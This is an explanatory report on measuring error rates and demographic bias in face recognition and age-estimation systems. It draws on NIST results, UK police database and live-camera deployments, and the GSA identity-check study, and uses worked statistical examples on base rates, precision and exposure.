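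The other proposed cause is that some faces are alike. NIST attributes false matches primarily to anatomical similarity, because they occur even in flawless photographs. Identical twins are the extreme case, and Britain's National Physical Laboratory included one pair among the 401 volunteers in its test of police software. The twins' photographs scored as high against each other as two photographs of one person normally do, but the software never mistook one twin for the other. There is less evidence about other relatives. Similarity might also explain the higher rates among young children, but developers may simply have fewer photographs of children to train on, and NIST's measurements can't separate the two explanations.

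Poor photographs are the main suspected cause of false non-matches. A camera set for one skin tone can underexpose darker skin or overexpose paler skin, and a fixed camera photographs very tall and very short people at an angle. The 2019 results fit this explanation. Black people had the lowest false non-match rates in US mugshots, which follow a photographic standard designed to work for all races, but people born in Africa and the Caribbean had some of the highest rates in border photographs, which were of poorer quality.

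That comparison is suggestive, but the two collections contain different people. Less time may also have passed between Black people's two mugshots, which could explain the low rate there because their faces would have aged less. Grother and colleagues did not relate errors to skin tone, partly because software that estimates skin tone may itself perform differently across groups.

Wrongful refusals and false matches have different causes, so operators need different repairs for each. Better lighting and an adjustable camera should reduce wrongful refusals at a passport gate, but they will do much less to reduce false matches. That requires different software or a higher threshold.

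### How a list multiplies false matches

In one-to-many search, false matches multiply with the length of the list, but who is on it matters too. Suppose a camera checks a passer-by from group g against a list. If the software compares the face with every entry separately and the rates are small, the chance of a false match is roughly

N₁f₁ + N₂f₂ + …

where N₁ is the number of people on the list from group 1, and f₁ is the false match rate between them and people from group g. Software seldom confuses people of different sexes or regions of birth, so most of the total comes from the passer-by's own group.

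In this invented example, the software falsely matches different people within group A once in a million comparisons and different people within group B 50 times in a million. It never matches a person from one group to a person from the other.

| People on the list | Innocent person from A flagged | Innocent person from B flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 980 from A, 20 from B | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| 900 from A, 100 from B | 0.09% | 0.5% |
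| 500 from A, 500 from B | 0.05% | 2.5% |
| 9,000 from A, 1,000 from B | 0.9% | 4.9% |

The software is the same in every row. With only 20 people from group B on the list, an auditor would find equal error rates for the two groups, despite the software's fiftyfold weakness on group B. If the shop later bans more people from group B, the rates diverge without any change to the software or the threshold. Making the whole list ten times longer raises both groups' rates almost tenfold.

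NIST's search test needs correcting for this effect. Its list holds 349,746 people, including 94,115 East Asian women, 27,994 Eastern European women and 10,675 West African women. East Asian women thus have about 3.4 times as many chances of a false match as Eastern European women, and dividing the 200-fold gap between their rates by 3.4 leaves a gap of about 60-fold per comparison. In another of NIST's examples, the rate for West African women is 19 times that for Eastern European women. West African women have less than half as many chances of a false match, so the correction widens the gap to about 50-fold per comparison. Both corrections assume that nearly all false matches are within a woman's own group and that the rates are low enough to be added together. The corrected gaps are close enough that the published gaps of 200-fold and 19-fold may reflect similar weaknesses.

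NIST warns that its false positive rates for this list do not apply to others. The formula also does not fit every product, since the search algorithms in which Grother and colleagues found no gaps between groups had false positive rates that hardly changed with list size. An operator therefore has to run searches against a list like its own.

### The algorithm behind Britain's Police National Database

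British police forces have used face recognition on the Police National Database for more than a decade. An officer submits a photograph of an unknown suspect, such as a security camera still, and the software looks for similar faces among about 19 million custody images, which police take when they detain someone. Forces run around 25,000 searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of tests on the system. The software is version 5.5 of FaceVACS-DBScan ID, made by the German company Cognitec. That version dates from 2020, and Cognitec has since reached version 5.9, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*.

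Searching the database, which does not control a gate, produces the same kinds of error as searching a watchlist. But a false match here harms an innocent person already in the database, whom police may then investigate, rather than the person in front of the camera.

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes a test of face recognition software that the Home Office commissioned. The 401 volunteers came from acting agencies and the police cadets. The laboratory searched for their photographs among about 180,000 custody images, with roughly 30,000 of each sex in each of three ethnic groups (Asian, Black and white). The images searched included another photograph of the volunteer in 3,513 searches and did not in 3,914. With no threshold applied, the software ranked the right person first in all but three of the 3,513 searches.

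The results below are for searches with a threshold. "Found" is the share of searches for people on the list that returned the right person. The other columns give the false positive identification rate, measured on searches for people not on the list.

| Threshold | Found | All | White | Asian | Black | Black men | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 26.8% | 71.6% |
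| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 6.2% | 38.5% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 0.4% | 9.9% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

As with the age buffer, raising the threshold shrinks the gap in percentage points but increases the ratio. Between 0.70 and 0.80, the gap between Black and white volunteers falls from 39 points to about 5, while the ratio rises from about 4 to more than 100. The ratio at 0.80 is very uncertain because the white rate of 0.04 per cent has a standard error of 0.04 per cent, as a single false match would produce. There is clearly still a gap at 0.80, and it is clearly concentrated among Black women, whose rate is about 25 times that of Black men. A table by ethnicity alone would have suggested a problem for Black men, who were hardly affected at this threshold.

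At 0.85, the differences in false positives are too small for the laboratory to call statistically significant, and at 0.90 there are no false positives. But raising the threshold to 0.90 creates a gap in how often the software finds volunteers who are on the list: it finds 97.9 per cent of the Asian volunteers, 91.3 per cent of the white volunteers and 86.9 per cent of the Black volunteers, including 83.0 per cent of the Black men. Missed matches benefit guilty people, but not their victims or the families of missing people whom police are trying to identify.

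The test list had 180,000 images, about a hundredth of the 19 million in the real database. If every comparison were independent and the mix of people stayed the same, a false positive rate of 0.4 per cent on the test list would become about 34 per cent on the real database. Real software may not scale this way, and the real database has a different mix of people. The percentages are good evidence about which groups the software confuses most, but they don't reliably show how often a police search returns the wrong person.

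The mix of people police search for also affects who turns up in the results. With equal numbers of searches for each group and a threshold of 0.70, Black women made up 37 per cent of the top-ranked false candidates. The laboratory then reweighted the searches to match arrest figures, and that share fell to 9 per cent. It concluded that the mix of searches can matter more than the algorithm. Yet under those arrest figures only 1 per cent of searches would be for Black women, so their share of false candidates would still be about nine times their share of searches. White men would account for 69 per cent of the searches and 29 per cent of the false candidates.

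### Raising the threshold, and lowering it again

Internal documents reported by Wilding and Boffey in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* show that police chiefs knew of the bias long before the public did. In September 2024, police leaders learned from the laboratory's findings that the software was more likely to suggest wrong matches when the suspect was a woman, Black, or aged 40 or under. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, ordered a higher threshold, but reversed the decision the next month after forces complained about losing investigative leads. Under the higher threshold, the share of searches returning a possible match had fallen from 56 to 14 per cent.

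According to the council's documents, the change greatly reduced the bias but had "a significant negative impact on operational effectiveness". Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's use of the technology, replied that convenience is a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights.

The fall from 56 to 14 per cent doesn't show how many useful leads police lost, because a search that returns nobody may have missed the culprit or may have avoided listing only wrong candidates. In the laboratory, raising the threshold all the way from 0.80 to 0.90 lowered the rate of correct matches by only about 7 percentage points, while the police lost three-quarters of their results. Either many of the lost results were wrong, or correct matches from blurred camera stills score much lower than those from the laboratory's clear photographs. Counting how many candidates officers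 confirmed at each threshold would have distinguished between these explanations.

The Home Office and the council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold is in use. The Home Office has said that at the operational setting, the software returns the right person in over 99 per cent of searches when that person is on the list. In the laboratory's results, this rate is 99.0 per cent at 0.80 and 97.4 per cent at 0.85, so the operational threshold is probably no higher than about 0.80, where the gaps between groups are large.

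The Home Office's main defence is human review. A trained operator looks at every candidate, then an investigating officer checks the match and seeks other evidence, and nobody acts on the software's result alone. By November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, though Wilding and Boffey point out that nobody knows how many people police questioned after a false match. The laboratory did not test human review. Grother and colleagues cite studies in which people were often poor at comparing unfamiliar faces, and their accuracy varied with the race and sex of both the reviewer and the person in the photograph. Human review probably removes many false matches, but it may not remove them equally for every group.

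### What has happened since publication

The Home Office published the laboratory's results on 4 December 2025. The next day, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, said it was disappointing to have learned of the bias only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies (*Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report*, 2025). The Association of Police and Crime Commissioners (APCC), which represents the elected officials who oversee forces, said that police had deployed the technology "without adequate safeguards in place".

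The police reissued their training and guidance. The Home Office asked the police inspectorate to investigate and said it had already bought a replacement algorithm from Idemia. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of tests on the Idemia software, it can run accurately at certain settings with no significant differences between groups. The Cognitec software had such settings too, so the benefit of the new software depends on whether police choose those settings and keep to them when they want more leads.

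The inspectorate reported in November 2026 that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which draws on the Guardian's coverage. Some investigators did not know that a match is only a lead, and in a small number of cases officers relied too heavily on matches and took inappropriate action. Users also submitted blurred photographs and photographs containing several faces. These findings weaken the Home Office's defence that human review would make up for the software's bias. The inspectors also found that forces had kept custody images they should have deleted, which exposes people who should not be in the database to false matches.

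CaraComp, citing the inspection, also reports that police ran 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026 and that 74 per cent returned at least one possible match. If these searches are the same kind as those in the council's documents, police now get results more often than before they raised the threshold. A week before the inspection report was published, the government promised new legal safeguards and an independent watchdog in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026).

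### Tests of live police systems

Live face recognition compares people walking past a camera with a watchlist, so a false match can affect someone immediately. Shaun Thompson, an anti-knife-crime campaigner in London, says police held him for 30 minutes after a camera misidentified him, and he is suing the Metropolitan Police.

The National Physical Laboratory has also tested live systems. Science & Technology in Policing's *Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology* (2023) presents the laboratory's work for the Metropolitan and South Wales forces, which use NEC software. The Cognitec test used photographs from the collection assembled for that work. Science & Technology in Policing's *Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm* covers a later test of software from the Israeli company Corsight. Despite such tests, Essex Police paused its live deployments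 after identifying possible accuracy and bias risks, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026).

A police force can usually make measured differences in false alerts disappear by raising the threshold, as the Cognitec results show. But a test with few false positives has little power to detect a difference between groups. The Cognitec software produced no false positives in 3,914 searches at a threshold of 0.90. If its true rate were 1 in 2,000, a test of that size would find none about one time in seven, even if the searches were independent. They were not, because each volunteer supplied about ten photographs. Only 111 of the volunteers were Black, so the test could easily miss a rate of 1 in 2,000 for Black passers-by and zero for everyone else.

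## Turning error rates into numbers of people

A system with a false alert rate of 1 in 2,000 would wrongly flag five people at a festival with 10,000 visitors and 500 at a railway station with a million passengers. To count the people harmed, an auditor has to know who arrives at the gate as well as how the software performs.

### Precision and the base rate

Let b be the base rate, the share of people at a gate who belong to the class it looks for. The gate flags a share h of those people and a share f of everyone else. Out of N people, it flags N × b × h correctly and N × (1 − b) × f wrongly. Precision is the correct flags divided by all the flags, and N cancels out:

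precision = bh ÷ (bh + (1 − b)f)

The Home Office's *Fact sheet on live facial recognition used by police* (2019) reports that, in early police trials, a person on the watchlist had up to a 90 per cent chance of triggering an alert (h), and false alerts amounted to at most 1 in 1,000 of the faces scanned (f). In an invented crowd of 100,000 people, 10 of them on the watchlist, rates of 90 per cent and 0.1 per cent would produce 9 correct alerts and about 100 false ones from the other 99,990 people. Precision would be 9 out of 109, or about 8 per cent.

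Each passer-by has a one in a thousand chance of a false alert, so for them the fact sheet correctly describes the chance of a mistaken identification as very low. But when an officer receives an alert, there is an eleven in twelve chance that it is wrong.

Changing only the number of listed people in the crowd changes the precision completely.

| Listed people among 100,000 | Found | False alerts | Precision |
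|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 100 | 0.9% |
| 10 | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| 100 | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 99 | 90% |

The same result is easier to see in odds. In the original crowd, people who are not on the list outnumber those who are by about 10,000 to 1. An alert multiplies the odds that a person is on the list by h ÷ f, which here is 900, so after an alert the odds are still about 11 to 1 against that person being on the list.

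The 0.1 per cent may also be an average of very different rates. Suppose that 80 per cent of the crowd belong to group A, with a false positive rate of 0.025 per cent, and 20 per cent to group B, with a rate of 0.4 per cent. The last two rows of the table assume that the 10 listed people divide between the groups in the same proportions and that the software finds 90 per cent of those in each group.

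| | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| People passing | 80,000 | 20,000 | 100,000 |
| False positive rate | 0.025% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| False alerts | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Listed people found | 7.2 | 1.8 | 9 |
| Precision | 26% | 2% | 8% |

Group B makes up a fifth of the crowd but receives 80 of the 100 false alerts. About one in four alerts about people in group A is correct, compared with about one in 45 for group B. Officers who judge the system from experience will learn how often its alerts are correct on average, and so will trust its alerts about group B too much. Even when error rates are identical, precision can differ between groups because listed people may be more common in one of them. Equal error rates and equal precision are both reasonable definitions of fairness, but they can conflict.

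### One age gate on two websites

An age gate is meant to stop minors, so h is the share of minors refused and f is the share of adults refused. Suppose two websites use the same gate, which lets through 5 per cent of minors and refuses 10 per cent of adults. Minors make up 2 per cent of visitors to the first site and 40 per cent of visitors to the second.

| Per 1,000 visitors | Site with 2% minors | Site with 40% minors |
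|---|---|---|
| Adults refused | 98 | 60 |
| Minors refused | 19 | 380 |
| Minors admitted | 1 | 20 |
| Share of refusals that are correct | 16% | 86% |
| Share of admitted visitors who are minors | 0.1% | 3.6% |

Both operators use the same software with the same threshold. The first turns away 117 in every 1,000 visitors, and five out of six of those turned away are adults. Its support staff will spend much of their time apologising to people with valid passports, and its managers may conclude that the software is broken. The second turns away 440 in every 1,000, nearly all of them children, and may conclude that the software works well.

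What a regulator finds depends on how it inspects the sites. If it sends 100 teenage testers to each site, about five will get into each, and the sites will look equally safe. If it counts complaints from adults, the first site will look worse. If it surveys the people who got in, it will find 20 times as many children per 1,000 visitors on the second site. The case for a stricter threshold is much stronger on the second site.

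Neither operator knows how many of its visitors are minors, but it can estimate the number from its overall refusal rate, r. If the two error rates are right, the share of minors is

(r − 0.10) ÷ (0.95 − 0.10)

The first site refuses 11.7 per cent of visitors, which implies that 2 per cent of its visitors are minors. The second refuses 44 per cent, which implies that 40 per cent are minors. When minors are rare, a small error in the adult refusal rate can change the estimate a lot. If the gate really refuses 11 per cent of adults rather than 10, the first operator's estimate should be 0.8 per cent instead of 2, while the second operator's would barely change.

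### What police forces have counted

Police cameras now produce far fewer false alerts than the 2019 figures allowed for. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports that cameras scanned more than three million faces between September 2024 and September 2025 and produced 10 false alerts, or about one per 300,000 faces. Officers did not stop four of the 10 people wrongly flagged and spoke to the other six for under five minutes each. The deployments led to 962 arrests, none after a false alert. Eight of the 10 people were Black, according to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*.

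At a false alert rate of 1 in 300,000, the system would produce a false alert for the invented crowd of 100,000 only about one time in three. If it found 9 of the 10 listed people, its precision would be 96 per cent instead of 8 per cent.

Later counts are similar. In the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition*, Commissioner Mark Rowley reports 12 false alerts from more than three million faces in the previous year. Greater Manchester Police's *Live facial recognition*, a reply to a freedom of information request, reports one confirmed false alert from 641,533 faces. The newest figures are in the Western Australia Police Force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology*, which covers a trial that ended on 31 October 2026. Cameras scanned 1,380,882 faces and produced 292 alerts, nine of them incorrect.

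Some official targets look very loose compared with these rates. When the Home Office tried live face recognition at the Welsh port of Holyhead in November 2025, it aimed for a false alert rate of 0.1 per cent, according to Biometric Update's *No false alerts in UK PoC of live facial recognition*. The system scanned about 7,500 faces, with two interventions and no false alerts. The target would have allowed seven false alerts at Holyhead, and 3,000 over the Metropolitan Police's three million faces.

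Two real trials in London show the effect of the base rate. In Croydon, in the south of the city, the Metropolitan Police fixed cameras to street furniture or buildings instead of using a van.

More than 470,000 people walked past the cameras in the Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition pilot, and there was one false alert, according to Manx Radio's *Met Police touts success of live facial recognition trial*. The Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* reports more than 170 arrests over the pilot's six months.

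The British Transport Police ran their own trial of facial recognition at London stations. By June 2026 they had scanned more than 330,000 faces, with one false alert and no correct ones, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports that the total later passed 500,000 faces at a cost of £320,000, still with one false match and no arrests resulting directly from the technology.

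| Deployment | Faces scanned | False alerts | False alerts per million faces | False share of alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metropolitan Police, 2024 to 2025 | over 3,000,000 | 10 | about 3 | 1% or less |
| Croydon fixed cameras | over 470,000 | 1 | about 2 | under 1% |
| London stations, to June 2026 | over 330,000 | 1 | about 3 | 100% |
| Western Australia, 2026 | 1,380,882 | 9 | 6.5 | 3% |

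For the first two rows, the last column treats each arrest as one correct alert. Some correct alerts don't end in an arrest, so the true shares are probably lower.

The station cameras were about as accurate per face as the ones in Croydon, but by June every alert at the stations had been wrong. The most likely reason is that hardly anyone on the railway police's list walked past. The software may also have missed people on the list who did, but we can't tell from the counts because nobody knows how many listed people pass a camera without setting off an alert.

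### False alerts per face and false alerts per alert

Police forces usually divide false alerts by faces scanned. The Metropolitan Police's figure is 0.0003 per cent. The Western Australia Police Force's is 0.00065 per cent, which the force says reflects "a high level of system accuracy". Dividing its nine false alerts by its 292 alerts instead gives 3 per cent.

Campaigners have preferred to divide false alerts by total alerts. Big Brother Watch, a British civil liberties group, cites a deployment at Oxford Circus in February 2020, when cameras scanned 8,600 faces and produced seven false alerts and one genuine one. The error rate was 0.081 per cent per face, but 87.5 per cent of the alerts were wrong. The group objects that a deployment with 100,000 faces, 17 false matches and no true ones could report an error rate of 0.017 per cent. The station trial illustrates the problem, since its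 error rate per face was very low but it found nobody. An earlier review of the force's trials, by Peter Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex, led to the Police Professional headline *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases*, which also counts errors per match.

The rate per alert depends on the crowd and the list as much as on the software, and it can rest on very few cases. The local news site South West Londoner reports that the false share of the Metropolitan Police's alerts fell from 87.5 per cent in 2020 to 0.56 per cent in 2025. The 2020 figure is identical to the one from Oxford Circus, so it is probably based on eight alerts from one day. The 2025 figure is favourable to the police, since it means that more than 99 per cent of alerts named the right person.

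Critics also divide by the number of faces scanned when doing so supports their case. A London Assembly press release says that the force scanned nearly two million faces from 2020 and made only 804 arrests, "an arrest rate of just 0.04%". Even perfect software would lead to few arrests per face scanned, because wanted people are rare. The rate fairly reflects how many people the police scan for each arrest, but it is a poor way to judge the software's accuracy.

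Someone deciding whether to walk past the van needs to know how many false alerts there are per face scanned, while an officer responding to an alert needs to know what share of alerts are false. Anyone can calculate both rates if a police force publishes its numbers of faces scanned, alerts and false alerts, as Western Australia's has done.

A correct alert may still lead to a stop that achieves little. *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London* (Garbett, 2026) counts 925 people whom officers stopped after an alert in 2025 but took no further action against, compared with 1,130 arrests. Garbett, a Green Party member of the London Assembly, wants the police to stop using the technology. Since there are about a dozen false alerts a year, the software must have identified nearly all of the 925 correctly. Watchlists include people under court orders, such as sex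 offenders, and officers may stop them just to check that they are keeping to their conditions. Precision measures how often the software identifies the right person, so it can't show whether the police had a good reason to stop that person.

### What eight out of ten can show

Big Brother Watch (2025) called it disturbing that 80 per cent of the people wrongly flagged in London were Black. The denominator of this percentage is the number of false alerts, so the figure isn't an error rate for Black people. That rate depends heavily on how many of the three million faces belonged to Black people. The police can't go back and count them, because they delete the biometric data of passers-by who match nobody.

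| Black share of faces scanned | False alerts, Black people | False alerts, everyone else | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 in 75,000 | 1 in 1,200,000 | 16 |
| 40% | 1 in 150,000 | 1 in 900,000 | 6 |
| 80% | 1 in 300,000 | 1 in 300,000 | 1 |

If a fifth of the faces scanned belonged to Black people, the gap in error rates is sixteenfold, the same as in the invented crowd. If four-fifths did, the error rates are equal, and Black Londoners received most of the false alerts only because most of the faces scanned were theirs.

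The Metropolitan Police, in a report that Garbett quotes, dismisses the imbalance as resting on "a very small sample size" and not statistically significant. Ten cases are too few to measure the gap precisely, but they are still informative. If a fifth of the faces belonged to Black people and every face was equally likely to trigger a false alert, Black people would receive eight or more of the ten false alerts less than once in 10,000 times. The force's defence therefore holds only if Black people made up a large share of the crowd. Otherwise, the software, the make-up of the watchlist or both produced more false matches for them.

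### Exposure

A group's exposure is how often its members encounter the system. If n people each pass the cameras c times a year, and each pass has a probability f of causing a false alert, the expected number of false alerts per year is about n × c × f. An audit of the software measures only f. The operator determines c by choosing where to put the cameras.

In a hypothetical city with 800,000 people in group A and 200,000 in group B, software wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 passers-by from either group. The police put most of their cameras where group B lives and shops, so its members pass a camera six times a year on average, while members of group A pass one once every two years. Group A receives 40 false alerts a year and group B receives 120. Although the error rates are equal, group B makes up a fifth of the population and receives three-quarters of the false alerts, and its members are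 on average 12 times as likely as members of group A to be wrongly flagged.

London's deployments are unevenly spread, though nobody has measured the effect this precisely. Garbett counts 75 deployments in Westminster since 2020, 55 in Croydon, 35 in Newham and one in Barnet. Of the 231 deployments in 2025, 145 were in wards where the White share of residents is below the London average, and 86 were in wards where it is above. These counts don't account for differences in the length of deployments or the size of the crowd. Many people who walk through Westminster live elsewhere, so the census is only a rough guide to whose faces the cameras scanned.

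The most common reason for a deployment is that the place is a crime hotspot. The force's policy defines a hotspot as an area 300 to 500 metres across where the crime rate, or its rate of increase, is in the top quarter for that local command. Every command has a top quarter, so the rule permits deployments all over London, and senior officers decide how many each area gets. Officers have told Garbett that arrests from the deployments do not count towards an area's crime rate. If they did, each deployment would help to justify the next one in the same place.

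There is a good argument for concentrating cameras in this way. If the base rate of wanted people is higher in a hotspot, the police scan fewer innocent people there for each wanted person they find. The yield can vary a lot by place. In Western Australia's trial, cameras produced about 7 alerts per 100,000 faces at the Perth Royal Show, an annual fair, compared with 24 per 100,000 in the rest of the trial. But innocent people in a hotspot bear more of the burden, because they pass the cameras more often than people elsewhere. A force that wants to defend its choice of sites needs to publish the benefit and the burden for each one.

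Exposure also varies within a group. At the Metropolitan Police's average of 1 false alert in 300,000 faces, a commuter who passes a fixed camera 500 times a year has about a 1 in 600 chance of a false alert over the year, assuming each pass is independent. In reality, most commuters resemble nobody on the list and will never set off an alert, while someone who closely resembles a listed person may set one off repeatedly. Watchlists have also grown, which raises the chance of a false match. At one deployment in July 2024, according to Garbett, the list held nearly 50 faces for every face the cameras scanned.

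When people cannot avoid a check, the number of wrongful refusals in each group depends on who has to take it and how often, as well as on the error rate. Suppose face-matching software wrongly rejects 1 per cent of genuine attempts in every group. A courier who takes a selfie check before each of 250 shifts a year will face two or three wrongful refusals a year on average, while a traveller who uses a passport gate four times a year will face one every 25 years. If most couriers in a city are migrants, migrants will face most of the wrongful refusals among couriers, even though the software is no worse at recognising them.

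At an age gate, a group's age distribution has a similar effect. If adults under 25 make up 20 per cent of one group's adult visitors and 10 per cent of another's, even a perfect estimator with a threshold of 25 will refuse the first group's adults twice as often.

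## Choosing the people and images to test on

The error rate measured in a test depends on the ages of the people tested. Suppose an 18-plus gate lets through no one under 14, 1 per cent of 14-year-olds, 3 per cent of 15-year-olds, 10 per cent of 16-year-olds and 30 per cent of 17-year-olds. A tester who recruits equal numbers of each age from 13 to 17 will correctly report a wrongful admission rate of 8.8 per cent. With the same software and threshold, the correct rate will be 2.4 per cent for equal numbers of every age from 0 to 17, and 30 per cent for 17-year-olds alone.

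Differences in age mix can also create an apparent gap in error rates between groups. In this invented test, the gate has the same error rates for both groups at every age, but the tester recruited most of group A's volunteers from a sixth-form college and most of group B's from a youth club.

| Age | Admitted, either group | Share of group A's sample | Share of group B's sample |
|---|---|---|---|
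| 13 | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| 14 | 1% | 10% | 20% |
| 15 | 3% | 20% | 20% |
| 16 | 10% | 20% | 10% |
| 17 | 30% | 40% | 10% |
| All minors tested | | 14.7% admitted | 4.8% admitted |

Group A's minors appear to get in three times as often as group B's. To remove the effect, the tester can calculate the rate at each age and then average the rates with the same weights for both groups:

adjusted rate = Σ wₐrₐ

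Here rₐ is the group's rate at age a, and wₐ is the share of age a in an age mix used for every group. If two groups have the same rate at every age, their adjusted rates are the same. The best weights are the shares of each age among the minors who try to get in, if the operator knows them.

### Gender Shades and the make-up of a benchmark

The make-up of a benchmark, a standard set of test cases used to compare products, can hide failures. The best-known demonstration is *Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, which tested software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guesses a person's sex from a photograph. About 80 per cent of the people in one widely used benchmark had lighter skin, as did 86 per cent in another. Buolamwini and Gebru built a more balanced set from portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in three African and three European countries.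 On these portraits, the products got the sex of darker-skinned women wrong up to 34.7 per cent of the time, compared with at most 0.8 per cent for lighter-skinned men.

An overall error rate can hide failures on a group that makes up a small share of the benchmark. If software is wrong about 35 per cent of darker-skinned women and 1 per cent of everyone else, its overall error rate is 2.7 per cent when darker-skinned women make up a twentieth of the faces, and 9.5 per cent when they make up a quarter.

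Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in 2019. Error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 18 to 30 percentage points at the three companies the first study had named. Two companies it had not named, Amazon and Kairos, misclassified 31 and 23 per cent of darker-skinned women. Being named in public seems to have prompted the three companies to improve their software. But developers can tune their software to a famous benchmark. Good results on official portraits of politicians are also weak evidence of how well the software will handle selfies taken in a dim hallway.

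### How the photographs were taken

The same software can do well on one kind of photograph and badly on another. For people aged 18 to 24, Hanaoka and colleagues measured an average error in estimated age of 3.0 years for incode-000 on photographs from immigration offices and 4.5 years on the poorer photographs from border crossings. For neurotechnology-000 the errors were 3.7 and 3.4 years, so the ranking of the two algorithms reversed. The collections show different people, which may explain part of the change, but a buyer still needs results on images like its own.

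The people a system will screen may also differ from the people in the test in ways that affect their faces. The British government wants to use facial age estimation on asylum seekers whose age is in doubt. The Week's *The UK's AI experiment on children seeking asylum* says a leaked Home Office report found the technology least accurate for people from countries such as Eritrea and Sudan. Many of the people who arrive in small boats come from these countries. For girls from sub-Saharan Africa, the estimates were wrong by 4.6 years on average. The report also warned that the software could be less accurate for people who looked older because of the "stress of travel". A test on well-lit photographs of rested people from all over the world would therefore understate the errors the software would make on these asylum seekers.

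### Stored photographs, staged tests and live records

Testers can run software on stored photographs, ask volunteers to use a complete system, or study the records of a gate in daily use.

| | Stored official photographs | Volunteers in a staged test | Records from live use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is in the test | Visa applicants, travellers, people under arrest | People who sign up | People who use the gate |
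| Source of the truth | Official records | Documents the organisers can check | Mostly missing |
| Best for measuring | Rare errors, single ages, small differences between products | Failures of cameras, instructions and document checks | Refusals, abandoned checks and delays |
| Weak on | Bad pictures and repeated attempts | Rare errors and determined cheats | Wrongful admissions |

NIST tests on stored photographs, so it can easily run the millions of comparisons needed to measure a false match rate of 3 in 100,000. But these photographs have already been taken, often with a trained official present, so the tests don't measure how often people can't get an app to accept a selfie.

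The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) runs staged tests, including some of online identity checks. Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues (2024), in *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification*, describe a DHS demonstration that splits such a check into validating the identity document, matching a selfie to the document, and confirming that the selfie shows a live person. Testing the parts separately shows which one fails, but not how many people the whole check refuses. Suppose the three parts wrongly refuse 4, 2 and 3 per cent of honest applicants. The whole check refuses 9 per cent if different people fail each part, but only 4 per cent if everyone who fails the second or third part also fails the first, for example because of a cracked camera.

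Staged tests can also separate the camera's effects from the software's. In *Demographic effects in facial recognition and their dependence on image acquisition* (2019), Cook, Howard and colleagues compared eleven commercial systems using volunteers at a DHS test site. People with darker skin tended to get lower similarity scores when the software compared two pictures of them. The size of the effect varied between systems and was almost negligible for the most accurate one. A test using one set of stored photographs would have missed this variation.

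Live records cover the right people and conditions, but they rarely show whether the system's decisions were correct. A website's records don't include the true ages of the visitors it admits, so they can't show how many were children. For refusals, the records give only part of the answer. Suppose an age gate refuses 1,000 people. 500 of them then show a document, and 480 of those turn out to be adults. The other 500 leave without showing one. The gate has wrongly refused at least 480 adults and perhaps as many as 980.

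One remedy is to send testers of known age through the live gate. The operator can then compare the gate's decisions with the testers' true ages under realistic conditions, but only for a small number of people, and few parents would agree to let a 14-year-old test the gate of a pornography site. The European Commission's guidelines for online platforms treat accuracy at the age threshold and reliability under real-world conditions as separate criteria, as Lueks and colleagues explain, so a good laboratory score alone doesn't satisfy them.

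### The General Services Administration's study of identity checks

The General Services Administration (GSA) runs Login.gov, which people use to sign in to US government services. The GSA tested major commercial face matching products and found "disproportionately high" false rejection rates for African Americans, according to FedScoop's *GSA tests find facial matching tech has ‘disproportionately high’ false rejection rates*. It then worked with Clarkson University on a much larger study, and Fatima and colleagues report the preliminary results.

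Between August 2023 and April 2024, 3,991 people completed the study. They used their own phones to photograph an identity document and take a selfie, and repeated this for each of five commercial products, in random order. Each product could reject them for any reason, such as a blurred document, a failed face match or a doubtful liveness check. The researchers reviewed every submission by hand to confirm it was genuine. They also submitted known fakes at random to make sure no vendor had tuned its product to accept everybody.

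Fatima and colleagues gave the products code names. The third column below shows the range they would expect for each group's refusal rate if a product treated all groups alike.

| Product | Genuine people refused | Expected range | Groups outside the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marmot | 10.5% | 6.0% to 15.0% | None |
| Badger | 14.3% | 6.4% to 22.2% | None |
| Wombat | 14.6% | 9.7% to 19.5% | Asian Americans and Pacific Islanders, below |
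| Dingo | 15.8% | 10.3% to 21.3% | Black people and people with the darkest skin tones, above |
| Hedgehog | 53.1% | 44.9% to 61.3% | None |

Dingo refused more than one in five Black participants and more than one in five participants with the darkest skin. No group fell outside Hedgehog's range, but it refused more than half of the genuine applicants, so treating groups alike is not enough to make a product usable.

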